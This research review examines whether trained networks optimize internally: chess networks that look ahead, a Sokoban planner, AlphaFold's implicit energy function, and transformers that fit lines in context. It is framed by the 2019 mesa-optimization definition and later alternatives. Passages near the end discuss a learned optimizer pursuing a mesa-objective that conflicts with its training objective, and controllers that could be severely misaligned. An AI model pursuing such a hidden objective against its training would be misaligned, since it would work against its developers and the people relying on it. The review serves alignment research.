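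This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues did not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions, or whether it compares different lines of play, which is what they suggest "search" would mean. Nobody seems to have run the same tests on Ruoss and colleagues' transformer. Jenner and colleagues think that transformer may also have learned to look ahead, since its design and strength are similar to Leela's.

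### Several moves and two alternatives

The follow-up is the third move, counting both players' moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela also uses information about the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh. With about 30 legal moves each turn, there are roughly 20 billion sequences of seven moves. Leela has 15 layers, so it can follow only a tiny fraction of them.

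Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which Leela gave probabilities of about one half each. Patching the square of one move's follow-up often made Leela more likely to choose the other move. So Leela's choice between two moves can depend on what would happen after each, which is closer to search than following a single line.

However, the evidence for look-ahead varied with the type of position. Patching the follow-up's square had a strong effect when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, but a weak effect when the follow-up captured the piece that the opponent had just moved. A general search procedure should treat both cases the same way, although Leela may store the information elsewhere in the second case.

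Cruz acknowledges that the results don't show whether Leela is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. Leela might have learned thousands of patterns such as "a sacrifice here works if a rook can reach that square." The rook's destination would then affect the choice of move, and a probe could detect it, even if Leela never worked through the moves in order.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a newer Leela network, BT4, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They trained simplified replacements for its layers that break the activations into separate features. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning, such as "squares that an enemy rook defends." They could then find the features that most affected the probability of each candidate move.

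BT4's two leading moves mostly depended on different features. The 100 most important features for each move overlapped by about 7% on average, and by less than 2% when BT4 clearly rated one move higher. In those clear cases, switching off a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but later features for the rival move by only 1.8%. BT4 therefore seems to assess candidate moves in parallel. Its design encourages this because the final layer scores each move from its start and end squares.

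BT4 can still miss very short solutions. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and another capture 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues removed a white pawn that was irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. Switching off the one feature that detects that pawn had almost the same effect. A program that tried every legal move and tested for checkmate would have found the winning move with or without the pawn.

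### Solutions that the last layers discard

Leela sometimes ranks the correct move first at an intermediate layer but chooses a different move at the end. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the network would choose after each layer if the later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles in which this happened, using the same version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues had studied.

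Leela's look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, which it failed to solve. Patching the follow-up's square had an effect similar to that in solved puzzles, though somewhat smaller, and probes could read the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, while Leela's late layers increasingly favored safe moves, and in 68% of the puzzles it played a quiet move instead.

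To test whether this caution caused the errors, the researchers steered the network by adding a fixed adjustment to its activations. With an adjustment that made it give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment did more than recover answers the network had already found.

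Leela's cautious choices on the forgotten puzzles were bad predictions of the search used in its training. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its effort went to the correct move. The training games probably contained few positions like these, and cautious moves usually work well in ordinary games.

Leela's value head gives a further reason to doubt that the network chooses moves by a consistent search. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. Comparing those two ratings before moving would have avoided nearly all of these mistakes.

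Even if a network perfectly predicts the move a search would play, that move may not be the best one for a network playing without search. For example, a sacrifice may work only if the player finds several difficult moves afterward. A search can calculate them, but a network without search may miss them. Miłosz and colleagues therefore had BT4 play against itself without search and rewarded it for good results. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly.

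A comparison version trained only on puzzles improved the most in puzzle accuracy but lost about 260 rating points in full games. Most of the evidence for look-ahead comes from puzzles, so we may not learn much from it about how these networks choose most of their moves.

### A Sokoban network that builds a plan

The clearest example of planning inside a network comes from Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so probably no efficient method solves every level.

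*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how one recurrent network plays a game. The network learned only from reward, without examples of good play or a built-in model of the game. It carries its activations over from one move to the next.

Many of these activations form maps of the board, which the researchers call path channels. Each map covers a direction of movement. A high number on a square in a "right" map for boxes means that the network plans to push a box to the right from there. The network builds its plan as follows:

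1. It marks possible first steps next to the boxes and possible last steps next to the targets.
2. It extends these paths a little at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. When a path runs into a wall or another obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that an alternative can emerge.
4. When two paths compete for the same box, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

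The researchers tested this account by erasing what the network had stored in its 59 path channels. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. The network also solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move, which would be surprising if it were only recalling a stored answer. It had trained on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when the researchers made its path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. They found the same kinds of mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

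This is much more like a search than anything researchers have found in Leela, because the network generates partial solutions, removes bad ones and chooses among the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it is a mesa-optimizer. Whether they are right depends partly on how explicitly a network has to represent its objective to count as one. In training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, but its path channels don't record a plan's length. It tends to take shorter paths only because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

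The Sokoban result shows that training by reward can produce planning in a network whose layers run repeatedly. It doesn't show that prediction leads to search, since this network never learned to predict anyone's moves.

### Could these networks pursue a different goal?

Look-ahead means using possible future moves to choose the current one. A general search procedure could do this for any objective. If the objective were to lose at chess as fast as possible, it would explore moves as before but score the results differently. None of these studies found a part of a network where someone could replace the objective this way. Steering Leela came closest, but it only made the network play less cautiously toward the same goal.

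Tests on unfamiliar positions give some idea of how far the learned skills extend. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer to predict Stockfish's preferred move. They removed from the training data all positions that can arise only after a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as boards with three white queens. On puzzles with such positions, 99.6% of the network's moves were legal and it solved 54.7%, close to the 58.8% it solved on ordinary puzzles.

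The network did much worse on artificial boards where White had up to 15 knights and four rooks against a lone king. About 90% of its moves were still legal, but only 13.8% were among Stockfish's ten best. This is a strict test, because many moves may be good on such boards. Still, a program that searches for checkmate could use the same procedure there as on ordinary boards. The network was also weaker than search-based engines at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, although it adapted its strategy somewhat.

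Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network on Horde, which changes one player's objective. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because it is built to pursue checkmate, so the researchers used a version that supports other rules. A search program can be tied to one goal, as a network can, but programmers can change the goal and keep the search. Nobody knows how to do this with a chess network without retraining it. The network also had no input that represented Black's new goal, so bad play at Horde wouldn't prove that it lacked an internal search.

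Hubinger and colleagues' expectation about chess therefore looks partly right. Leela's network learned to look several moves ahead and can weigh at least two alternatives, though nobody programmed it to. But it reached that level of play while still overlooking some checkmates in one move, and there is so far no sign that it contains a search that could be used for another objective.

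## What does protein structure prediction show about skipping the search?

Unlike a chess engine, whose programmers chose its objective, a protein has no objective, but it still folds into a shape whose energy is at or near the lowest available. Neural networks can now predict many of these shapes in minutes without simulating the folding, and researchers have tested what one such network needs to do this.

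### An optimum without an optimizer

Proteins are chains of amino acids. Most chains fold into one particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Christian Anfinsen found that the enzyme ribonuclease could unfold completely and then regain its shape. This work led to the "thermodynamic hypothesis", which Anfinsen (1972) stated in a Nobel lecture. It holds that a protein's natural shape is the one that minimizes the free energy of the whole system, including the surrounding water. Free energy reflects both the attractions between atoms and the disorder of the system. It plays the role of the objective to be minimized.

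Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, explained why a protein can't find this shape by trying every possibility. A chain of 150 amino acids has about 450 angles that can vary, which allows some 10^300 configurations. Proteins fold within seconds, so they can try about 10^8 of these at most. Karplus (1997), in *The Levinthal paradox*, calculates the search time for a shorter chain. If 100 amino acids have 10^70 configurations and each takes 10^−11 seconds to try, trying them all would take 10^59 seconds, or about 3 × 10^51 years.

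The puzzle disappears if partly correct shapes already have lower energy. Suppose each of the 100 amino acids has five possible positions, which gives about 10^70 combinations. If each could find its own best position regardless of the others, 500 trials would be enough. Real amino acids interact, even when they are far apart on the chain, and Karplus explains that these interactions make the general problem NP-hard. But a modest bias toward the correct positions is enough to guide the chain. *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) analyzes a simple model in which locally wrong positions have slightly higher energy, by only a few times the typical energy of thermal motion. This bias reduced the folding time to a biologically realistic one.

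Not every chain folds so easily. Karplus describes simulations of 200 random 27-bead chains, each with about 10^16 configurations, in which at least 30 folded in around 5 × 10^7 steps. Levinthal doubted that a random sequence of 150 amino acids would have a unique shape. Natural selection has presumably favored sequences that fold reliably, so real proteins are probably much easier cases than the NP-hardness result suggests.

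A protein may also settle into a shape that doesn't have the lowest possible energy. Levinthal studied a mutant enzyme that could fold only below 37°C but, once folded, remained stable up to 90°C. This suggests that the shape a protein reaches depends on its folding route as well as the final energy. Levinthal thought a protein only had to reach an energy minimum deep enough to hold it. If so, even a perfect calculation of the lowest-energy shape could give the wrong answer.

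### AlphaFold without the folding

The first version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, still ran a search. A neural network predicted the distances and angles within a protein, and the program turned them into a scoring function for that protein. *AlphaFold's Bayesian Roots in Probability Kinematics* (2025) explains that the program then adjusted the protein's angles to minimize the score.

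AlphaFold 2 outputs the positions of the atoms directly. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports its results in a 2020 blind test on newly solved structures. AlphaFold 2's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Predicting the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

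The network's calculation doesn't resemble folding. It starts with every amino acid at the same point and moves each one separately, often breaking the chain along the way. An optional last step uses gradient descent on a conventional model of physical energy. This repairs impossible bonds but doesn't make the overall structure more accurate.

Biologists can therefore predict the final structures of many proteins well without knowing how those proteins fold. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over whether a protein can fold by many routes or must assemble small units in a fixed order, and this dispute remains unresolved despite AlphaFold's success.

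AlphaFold skips the folding but still takes multiple steps to reach its answer. Jumper and colleagues trained additional networks to read out a structure after each of its 48 main blocks. The system runs these blocks four times, which gave 192 successive structures. For one protein, LmrP, the right structure appeared within the first few layers. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the structure changed several times and needed nearly the full depth of the network. The researchers describe this as the network searching and rearranging. The readouts show repeated improvement, but they alone can't establish whether the network compares alternatives.

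### Hints from evolution

AlphaFold 2 also relies on a multiple sequence alignment, a table of related proteins from many organisms with matching positions lined up in columns. Suppose two amino acids with opposite charges touch in the folded protein. A mutation that reverses one charge makes them repel, so selection tends to favor a second mutation that reverses the other. The two columns then change together, which is evidence that the positions are close in space. A chain of 150 amino acids has 11,175 pairs, and even a partial list of the pairs that touch rules out most shapes.

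Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 sequences, while sequences beyond about 100 add little. They suggest the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but not to refine it.

Natural selection produced the evidence in the alignment by eliminating organisms whose proteins worked badly. AlphaFold 2 can avoid much of the search partly because its input contains the results of this earlier search, which narrow the possible structures.

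### Recognizing a shape it couldn't find

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, tested what the network can do without those hints. They hypothesized that AlphaFold 2 had learned something like an energy function, which scores how well a shape suits a sequence, but needed the alignment to find the right region of possible shapes.

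They used 133 proteins with known structures, each with thousands of candidate shapes, some nearly right and others badly wrong. AlphaFold 2 can accept the structure of a related protein as a template, so they entered each candidate as one. They left out the alignment, replaced the template's amino acid sequence with blanks and removed most of the side chains, whose atoms could have revealed that sequence. The network then had the target sequence and a possible shape, but no evidence from evolution.

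They scored each candidate by multiplying AlphaFold's two measures of confidence in its output by the similarity between that output and the candidate. They then compared the resulting ranking with the candidates' true quality, measured by TM-score. A TM-score of 1 means that two shapes are identical. DeepAccNet is another neural network, and Rosetta uses an energy function that people designed.

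| Method | Rank correlation with true quality | Average TM-score of the top choice |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, no alignment | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta | 0.760 | 0.901 |

When AlphaFold 2 had neither an alignment nor a candidate, its predictions for these proteins had an average TM-score of only 0.408, so it could identify good structures that it couldn't produce without them. It also did better than every competing method at choosing among candidates from the 2020 blind test, whose structures were newer than its training data.

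Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that the network had learned an energy function that works without the alignment, and that it uses the alignment to solve the global search problem. Once the alignment has led it to roughly the right shape, the later layers may improve that shape step by step. Local improvement alone wouldn't be enough, because minimizing the energy of a computer model only takes it to the nearest local minimum, as Levinthal (1968) noted.

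If the network was missing only a search, adding one should help. Roney and Ovchinnikov connected two copies of AlphaFold, one proposing shapes and the other scoring them, and used gradient ascent to change the proposals to raise their score. Without any alignment, this improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins. The search sometimes got stuck on bad shapes, as local searches can.

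They use "energy" to mean any score that is best near the true structure, not a physical quantity, so their results don't show how closely the score follows physics. A network could also rank candidates well by learning what real proteins usually look like.

### Physics or familiarity?

*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (Walker, Fujimura and colleagues, 2025) compares AlphaFold's confidence with measured energies for LC8, a small protein that attaches to many others at a short stretch of their sequence. AlphaFold 2 predicted structures with nearly every tested sequence placed against LC8, including sequences that don't bind. Its confidence scores were more informative, and a strict threshold on them misclassified 5.5% of nonbinders and 28.1% of binders.

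The scores barely tracked binding strength across all the sequences, but they tracked it fairly well within some groups of similar sequences. In one group of 18 predictions, a confidence score accounted for about 60% of the variation in binding strength. The network also made errors that a good model of the physics should avoid. Replacing three key amino acids with alanine stops LC8 from binding, yet such mutants of strong binders made up between a sixth and a half of the false positives, depending on the threshold.

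Walker and colleagues considered whether AlphaFold memorized structures, learned the true energy function, or learned an inaccurate one that resembles the true one only near its minima. They favored the last explanation, which makes sense because the training data consist almost entirely of stable structures and so contain little information about the energies of unstable ones.

The conclusion is more trustworthy than the odds they gave for it. They estimated how likely each of nine findings would be under each explanation, and the combined estimates favored an inaccurate energy function over memorization by 86 decibels, or about 400 million to one. But the estimates were personal judgments, and nearly half of the 86 decibels came from two closely related findings.

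Other tests point toward memorization. Some proteins can switch between two folds, so a good energy function should score both favorably. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, combined more than 280,000 predictions from versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. They report a 35% success rate for one set of these proteins and attribute some of the successes to structures in the training data.

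In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) damaged 200 protein sequences by swapping amino acids for unsuitable ones, for example replacing small water-repelling ones with large water-attracting ones. Even with 40% of the sequence changed, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. Its confidence was higher when its training data contained a protein with a similar shape (a correlation of 0.39), but similarity to that protein's sequence made almost no difference.

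Nobody made these damaged proteins in a laboratory to check their shapes, but it is unlikely that most would keep their folds. Memorization is one possible explanation for the result. Feldman and colleagues suggest another, that the alignment may compensate for the damage because the related sequences still indicate the original shape. ESMFold, which is less accurate and doesn't use alignments, changed its predictions sooner.

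Another possible explanation is the training task. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 to output the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of solved structures. Chains that can't hold a shape seldom appear there, so a network trained on the archive learns to predict a protein's shape assuming it has one, and gets little practice at recognizing chains that don't fold. Given a ruined sequence, it can therefore predict a physically wrong structure that is still a reasonable guess at what the archive would contain.

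Evidence from 2026 is still mixed on whether structure prediction models have learned physics. *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* found that AlphaFold 3 did significantly better on antibodies and the molecules they attach to when its training data included a similar pair. Its successes with them may therefore not come entirely from physics, even though such pairs should show no coordinated evolution for it to use instead. By contrast, *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) systematically altered AlphaFold 2's weights and reports that they encode more about a protein's possible shapes than the single one it normally outputs. Developers may be able to encourage models to learn physics. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) describes a model that performed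 well across several tasks only when its training included predicting energy.

These studies suggest that AlphaFold's scoring of shapes can carry over to new proteins, but is unreliable for shapes far from the stable structures it learned from. That is enough to predict the structures of most natural proteins, but it is much less than a full model of folding.

### Light takes the quickest path

Light also follows an optimal path without searching for it, and a formula is enough to predict that path. Pierre de Fermat proposed in the 17th century that light travels between two points by the quickest route. The University of Virginia's *Fermat's Principle of Least Time* repeats the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison with a lifeguard trying to reach a swimmer. Running is faster than swimming, so the fastest route covers more beach and less water than a straight line.

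Suppose light travels 1.5 times as fast in air as in glass. Let a and b be the angles of the ray in air and in glass, measured from the perpendicular to the surface. Moving the entry point a tiny distance d along the surface lengthens the path in air by d · sin a and shortens the path in glass by d · sin b, but each unit of glass takes 1.5 times as long to cross. At the quickest route the two effects cancel, so

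sin a = 1.5 · sin b.

A ray that arrives at 30° therefore continues at about 19.5°. The rule that gives this angle is a first-order condition, like the one that gave the seller's price. *Section 26–3 Fermat's principle of least time* (2020) points out that a path can meet this condition without being the quickest.

Nautilus recounts that Claude Clerselier, an expert on light in Fermat's time, objected that the principle credits nature with knowledge, since light would have to know which route is quickest before taking it. The modern answer is that light spreads out as a wave, without anything comparing the routes. MIT's *Fermat's principle of least time* explains that waves along most routes arrive out of step with their neighbors and cancel. Waves near the quickest route reinforce one another because their travel times hardly differ.

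Christiaan Huygens's construction gives the same path without using the idea of an optimum. In it, every point on a wavefront sends out a small new wave, and these combine to form the next wavefront. The University of Oregon's *Ray Optics via Fermat's Principle* (2024) calls the two descriptions geometrically equivalent. Whether light "optimizes" therefore depends on the description used, but the angle in the glass and the work needed to predict it are the same under both.

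### Optimizing and inert processes

It is tempting to divide a predictor's data into the products of optimizers, which it might have to search to predict, and the products of inert processes, which it can predict in some simpler way. Cases from economics, mathematics and physics don't fit that division:

| | Short calculation | No known shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody is optimizing | Equilibrium bids in a symmetric first-price auction | Many new proofs |
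| Nobody is optimizing | The angle of light in glass | Repeated squaring with a large divisor of unknown factors |

Proteins are hard to classify as either optimizers or inert systems. A folding chain doesn't compare alternatives, so it looks inert, but its shape scores well on a definite quantity and natural selection shaped its sequence. How hard the shape is to predict depends on what information the predictor has besides the sequence. AlphaFold 2 usually finds the shape when given a good alignment of related sequences, but it usually fails when given only the sequence, even though the protein and the physics are the same.

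## Does computing an optimum by formula count as mesa-optimization?

A network that has learned the formula (10 + c)/2 for the seller's best price outputs an optimum every time without comparing prices, much as a protein folds into a low-energy shape without comparing alternatives. Such a network is not a mesa-optimizer under the definition that introduced the term. Other definitions use different criteria, and machine-learning researchers have applied the term to networks that do little more than fit a straight line.

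### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through candidates, such as possible outputs or plans, for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A "mesa-optimizer" is the whole network that meets this description, not a separate agent inside it.

The word "internally" excludes the bottle cap and most image classifiers. Training optimizes a classifier to make few mistakes, but the classifier doesn't usually optimize anything itself. The requirement for a set of candidates excludes the pricing formula, which produces one price without comparing alternatives.

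The requirement for an explicit objective is the hardest to apply. The Sokoban network, for example, searches for paths and tends to find short ones, but it doesn't record how long they are.

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the objective a system uses from the one its behavior suggests. An observer can attribute an objective to anything, even a bottle cap, though that objective would only be "behave like a bottle cap." The mesa-objective is the one a mesa-optimizer uses to choose among its possible outputs. Once training ends, the base objective no longer affects those choices, so the network follows the mesa-objective when the two conflict.

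Hubinger and colleagues focus on search because they worry about systems that push consistently toward an unsafe outcome. They admit that a system may do this without search, in which case their definition misses some dangerous systems that use formulas or rules of thumb. The definition also includes some harmless systems if search doesn't guarantee such consistency.

### Is solving equations a kind of search?

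Alignment researchers argued about this question in a 2022 online discussion. One participant considered a program more search-like the more possible actions it lists and evaluates. By this standard, a chess program that examines millions of positions is clearly searching, and a thermostat clearly isn't. Gauss–Jordan elimination, the textbook method of solving linear equations by subtracting multiples of one from another, can compute an optimum without evaluating any possibilities. The participant thought it would be strange to call that search.

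An opponent defined a general search method by what it can do, which is to take any objective from a broad class and return an answer that scores well. On this view, listing candidates is just one inefficient way to do that. Gradient descent works almost entirely by following slopes instead of scoring candidates directly. People solving hard problems also test few complete solutions and spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies. Both participants agreed that people work this way, but one took it as proof that good search needs little listing, while the other concluded that human problem-solving is not very search-like.

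Someone else objected that the broad definition seems to cover every way of solving problems, even a lookup table. The reply was that the definition excludes methods that work on only a few problems. The dispute is then about how broad a class of problems a method must solve to meet the definition. Gauss–Jordan elimination can minimize any bowl-shaped quadratic function, with any number of variables, because the first-order conditions are linear equations. But it can't choose a chess move or find the highest of several peaks.

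Much of this disagreement is about words, as one side acknowledged. But the defender of the broad definition made the substantive point that arguments about mesa-optimization concern general problem-solving ability. A system that could achieve any goal somebody gave it would be just as powerful if it never listed candidate solutions.

Another forum user proposed a task that seems to require a network to optimize. The network receives the coefficients of a polynomial P and has to output the x between 0 and 1 that maximizes P(x). The user couldn't imagine a network doing this well without some sort of search or optimization, such as testing many values of x or using the derivative. Someone replied that a network might learn a good approximate lookup table instead.

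How much optimization the task needs depends on the polynomial. For P(x) = bx − x², the slope is zero at b/2, so the answer is b/2 or, if that lies outside the range, the nearest endpoint. A network could learn that formula and never compare two values. For a cubic, it could find the peak with the quadratic formula, but it would still have to compare the peak with the endpoints. When P has degree six, finding where its slope is zero means solving an equation of degree five, and there is provably no general formula for such equations that uses only arithmetic and roots. The network would need another method, such as repeatedly improving a guess.

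### Fitting a line to three points

Researchers have studied a simpler optimization task in much more detail. They train a transformer to predict the y that matches a new x, given some example pairs of numbers (x, y). This is a form of in-context learning, which means learning a task from examples in the input without changing the network's weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that linear regression, or fitting a line, is useful here because statisticians already know the right answers, so researchers can ask which known algorithm a network is using.

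Suppose the examples are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6), and the new x is 3. The least-squares method chooses a and b in y = a + bx to minimize the sum of the squared errors. Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives two equations, known as the normal equations:

3a + 3b = 9

3a + 5b = 14

The numbers in the equations come from the data. There are three points, the x values sum to 3, their squares to 5, the y values to 9, and the products xy to 14. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2b = 5, so b is 2.5, a is 0.5, and the prediction at x = 3 is 8. This is small-scale Gauss–Jordan elimination, and it never measures how well any line fits.

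Gradient descent approaches the best line gradually. The best line always passes through the average point, here (1, 3), so only the slope b is unknown. Measured from the averages, the products xy add up to 5 and the squares of x to 2. With a step size of 0.3, each step changes b by 0.3 · (5 − 2b). Starting from 0, the slope goes to 1.5 and then to 2.1, and the prediction goes from 3 to 6 to 7.2. Each candidate is better than the one before, but gradient descent doesn't calculate the total error of any of them either, only the direction that reduces it.

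A third method, which Isaac Newton's name is attached to, approximates the division 5/2 using only multiplication and subtraction. It improves a guess m at 1/2 by replacing it with m(2 − 2m), and the slope is then 5m. Starting both methods from a slope of 1.5 gives:

| Further steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope by gradient descent | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.34 | 2.436 |
| Slope by Newton's method | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.436 | 2.498 |

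Each gradient step reduces the error to 40% of its previous value, while each Newton step squares the fraction of error that remains, so Newton's method soon has far less error. "Unrolling" either method means giving a network a fixed number of steps, each performed by its own layer or layers.

### Which method do trained transformers use?

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer, in a simplified form called linear attention, can carry out one gradient step. In the example, the new x is 2 above the average. The layer multiplies this 2 by each example's x, again measured from the average, and uses the results to weight the examples' y values. Adding these up gives 2 · [(−1)(−2) + (0)(−1) + (1)(3)] = 10. Multiplying by the step size of 0.3 and adding the average y of 3 gives 6, the same prediction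 as the first gradient step.

They then trained such layers on random regression problems. A single trained layer behaved almost exactly like one step of gradient descent, and deeper networks improved on plain gradient descent by also adjusting the inputs. They called the trained networks mesa-optimizers, citing Hubinger and colleagues, and suggested that language models may learn from examples similarly.

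Theoretical work supports part of this. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) proved that a transformer can carry out a gradient step for a related regression problem, but not that training finds the weights to do so. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proved that a one-layer linear transformer learns through training to take one gradient step on a least-squares problem if the data meet a certain condition. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposed that training on next-token prediction gives transformers an internal, gradient-based learning algorithm that nobody designed.

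Deeper transformers seem to use something faster than plain gradient descent. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) worked out what a GPT-2-style network would predict if it stopped after each layer. The predictions closely matched those of Newton's method, with each middle layer making about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The network also performed well on data for which gradient descent is slow.

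This evidence rests on similar predictions, which different algorithms can produce. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a variant of gradient descent can match the speed of Newton's method. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) likewise compares each layer to a complex form of gradient descent, with step sizes that adapt to the noise in the data.

*Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence because the researchers extracted an algorithm from the weights. They trained transformers to fill in a missing block of a table of numbers. Some had no restrictions, some had limited computation, and some had their data split across several simulated machines. After simplifying the weights, the researchers found that all three kinds used the same two-line update, closely related to Newton's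 method. Running that update on its own reproduced the networks' internal activations almost exactly.

A small transformer can also learn something close to the formula. Attention multiplies and adds but doesn't divide, which is why gradient descent suits it. But transformers also contain layer normalization, which divides a set of numbers by their standard deviation. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) describes a two-layer transformer that uses this step to approximate the least-squares formula when there are many examples. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026) describes a later design that doesn't need many examples.

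The later work also trained ten transformers of this size on exact least-squares answers and checked whether the normalization step was doing the division. The correlation that would indicate this was above 0.9 in only two. The most accurate network's output matched the formula's terms almost perfectly. That network had only two layers, but its average squared error was 0.000058, about what four well-tuned gradient steps would achieve. Hagiwara suggests that small networks learn the formula because they are too shallow for enough gradient steps, so larger ones may not learn it.

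Several of the other eight were nearly as accurate. One had an error of 0.000095 and a correlation of just 0.35, so it may have used a different method. Someone who saw only the predictions would have trouble telling these networks apart, even though one might count as a mesa-optimizer and another might not.

It's also unclear how far the results apply to large language models, which handle much messier tasks. Fu and colleagues cite one group that found that language models learn from examples in a prompt much as they would from further training by gradient descent, and another that disputes this.

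Engineers can also build optimization into a model. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) describes language models with up to a billion parameters whose layers solve a least-squares problem at each token, using a standard solver that can take more steps when the problem is harder. These models predicted text better than earlier recurrent networks. Training determines what each layer fits, but the engineers chose the form of the objective and the solver, so this isn't the unplanned optimization that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

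It is doubtful that the trained regression networks meet the 2019 definition. Gradient steps produce a series of candidates, but these are lines, not actions or plans, and no part of the network needs to store the sum of squared errors. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* warns that a loose reading of the definition would include attention itself, since attention scans many inputs and gives some of them more weight. It argues that the useful question is whether a network can plan far enough ahead to do serious harm.

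### Steering without search

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, written in response to the 2019 definition, divides optimization into two clusters. A selection process can try any candidate, get a score for it and try again, and only its final choice matters. A control process acts in the world and gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to correct its course as it flies, and every correction affects what it can do next.

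The 2019 definition covers selection and leaves out most control. Demski's examples range from bottle caps through thermostats and plants to guided missiles and chess programs. A missile might track its target with a simple model of the world and plan its course by explicit formulas. It would have no goal in the 2019 sense, although it pursues its target very effectively. A chess program is a controller that uses selection to choose each move. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before chess programs in this range, and that a controller without internal search could be severely misaligned, though it wouldn't explicitly plan a betrayal.

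Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system by its behavior, not its internal mechanism. A system qualifies if it tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If somebody changes its current estimate while it is running, it still ends up at 1.414.

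The line-fitting example behaves the same way. If somebody changes the slope to 10 partway through gradient descent, the next steps bring it to 5.5, 3.7 and 2.98, on the way back to 2.5. But if somebody changes 2b = 5 to 2b = 9 during elimination, the answer is 4.5 and no later step corrects it. By Flint's test, computing an optimum by formula differs from approaching it step by step, even when both give the same answer.

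Under this definition, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system, and so is a protein that refolds after something unfolds it, but a feed-forward network that recognizes faces is not. The answer can also depend on what counts as part of the system. For example, chess tables cover every position with up to seven pieces, and a computer can use them to find a best move without any search. The table alone does nothing, but a computer that plays from it will force checkmate from any winning position, and if somebody moves a piece during the game, it can look up the new position and carry on. The table and the board together are therefore an optimizing system.

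### Five cases

The next table applies three of the definitions to the calculation alone, leaving out anything it might control:

| | 2019 definition | Handles any objective from a broad class | Recovers from a disturbance (Flint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No | No |
| Bidding formula, v(n − 1)/n | No | No | No |
| General equation solver | No | Within limits | No |
| Unrolled Newton steps | Doubtful | Within limits | Partly |
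| Tree search | Yes | If its scoring rule can be changed | Sometimes |

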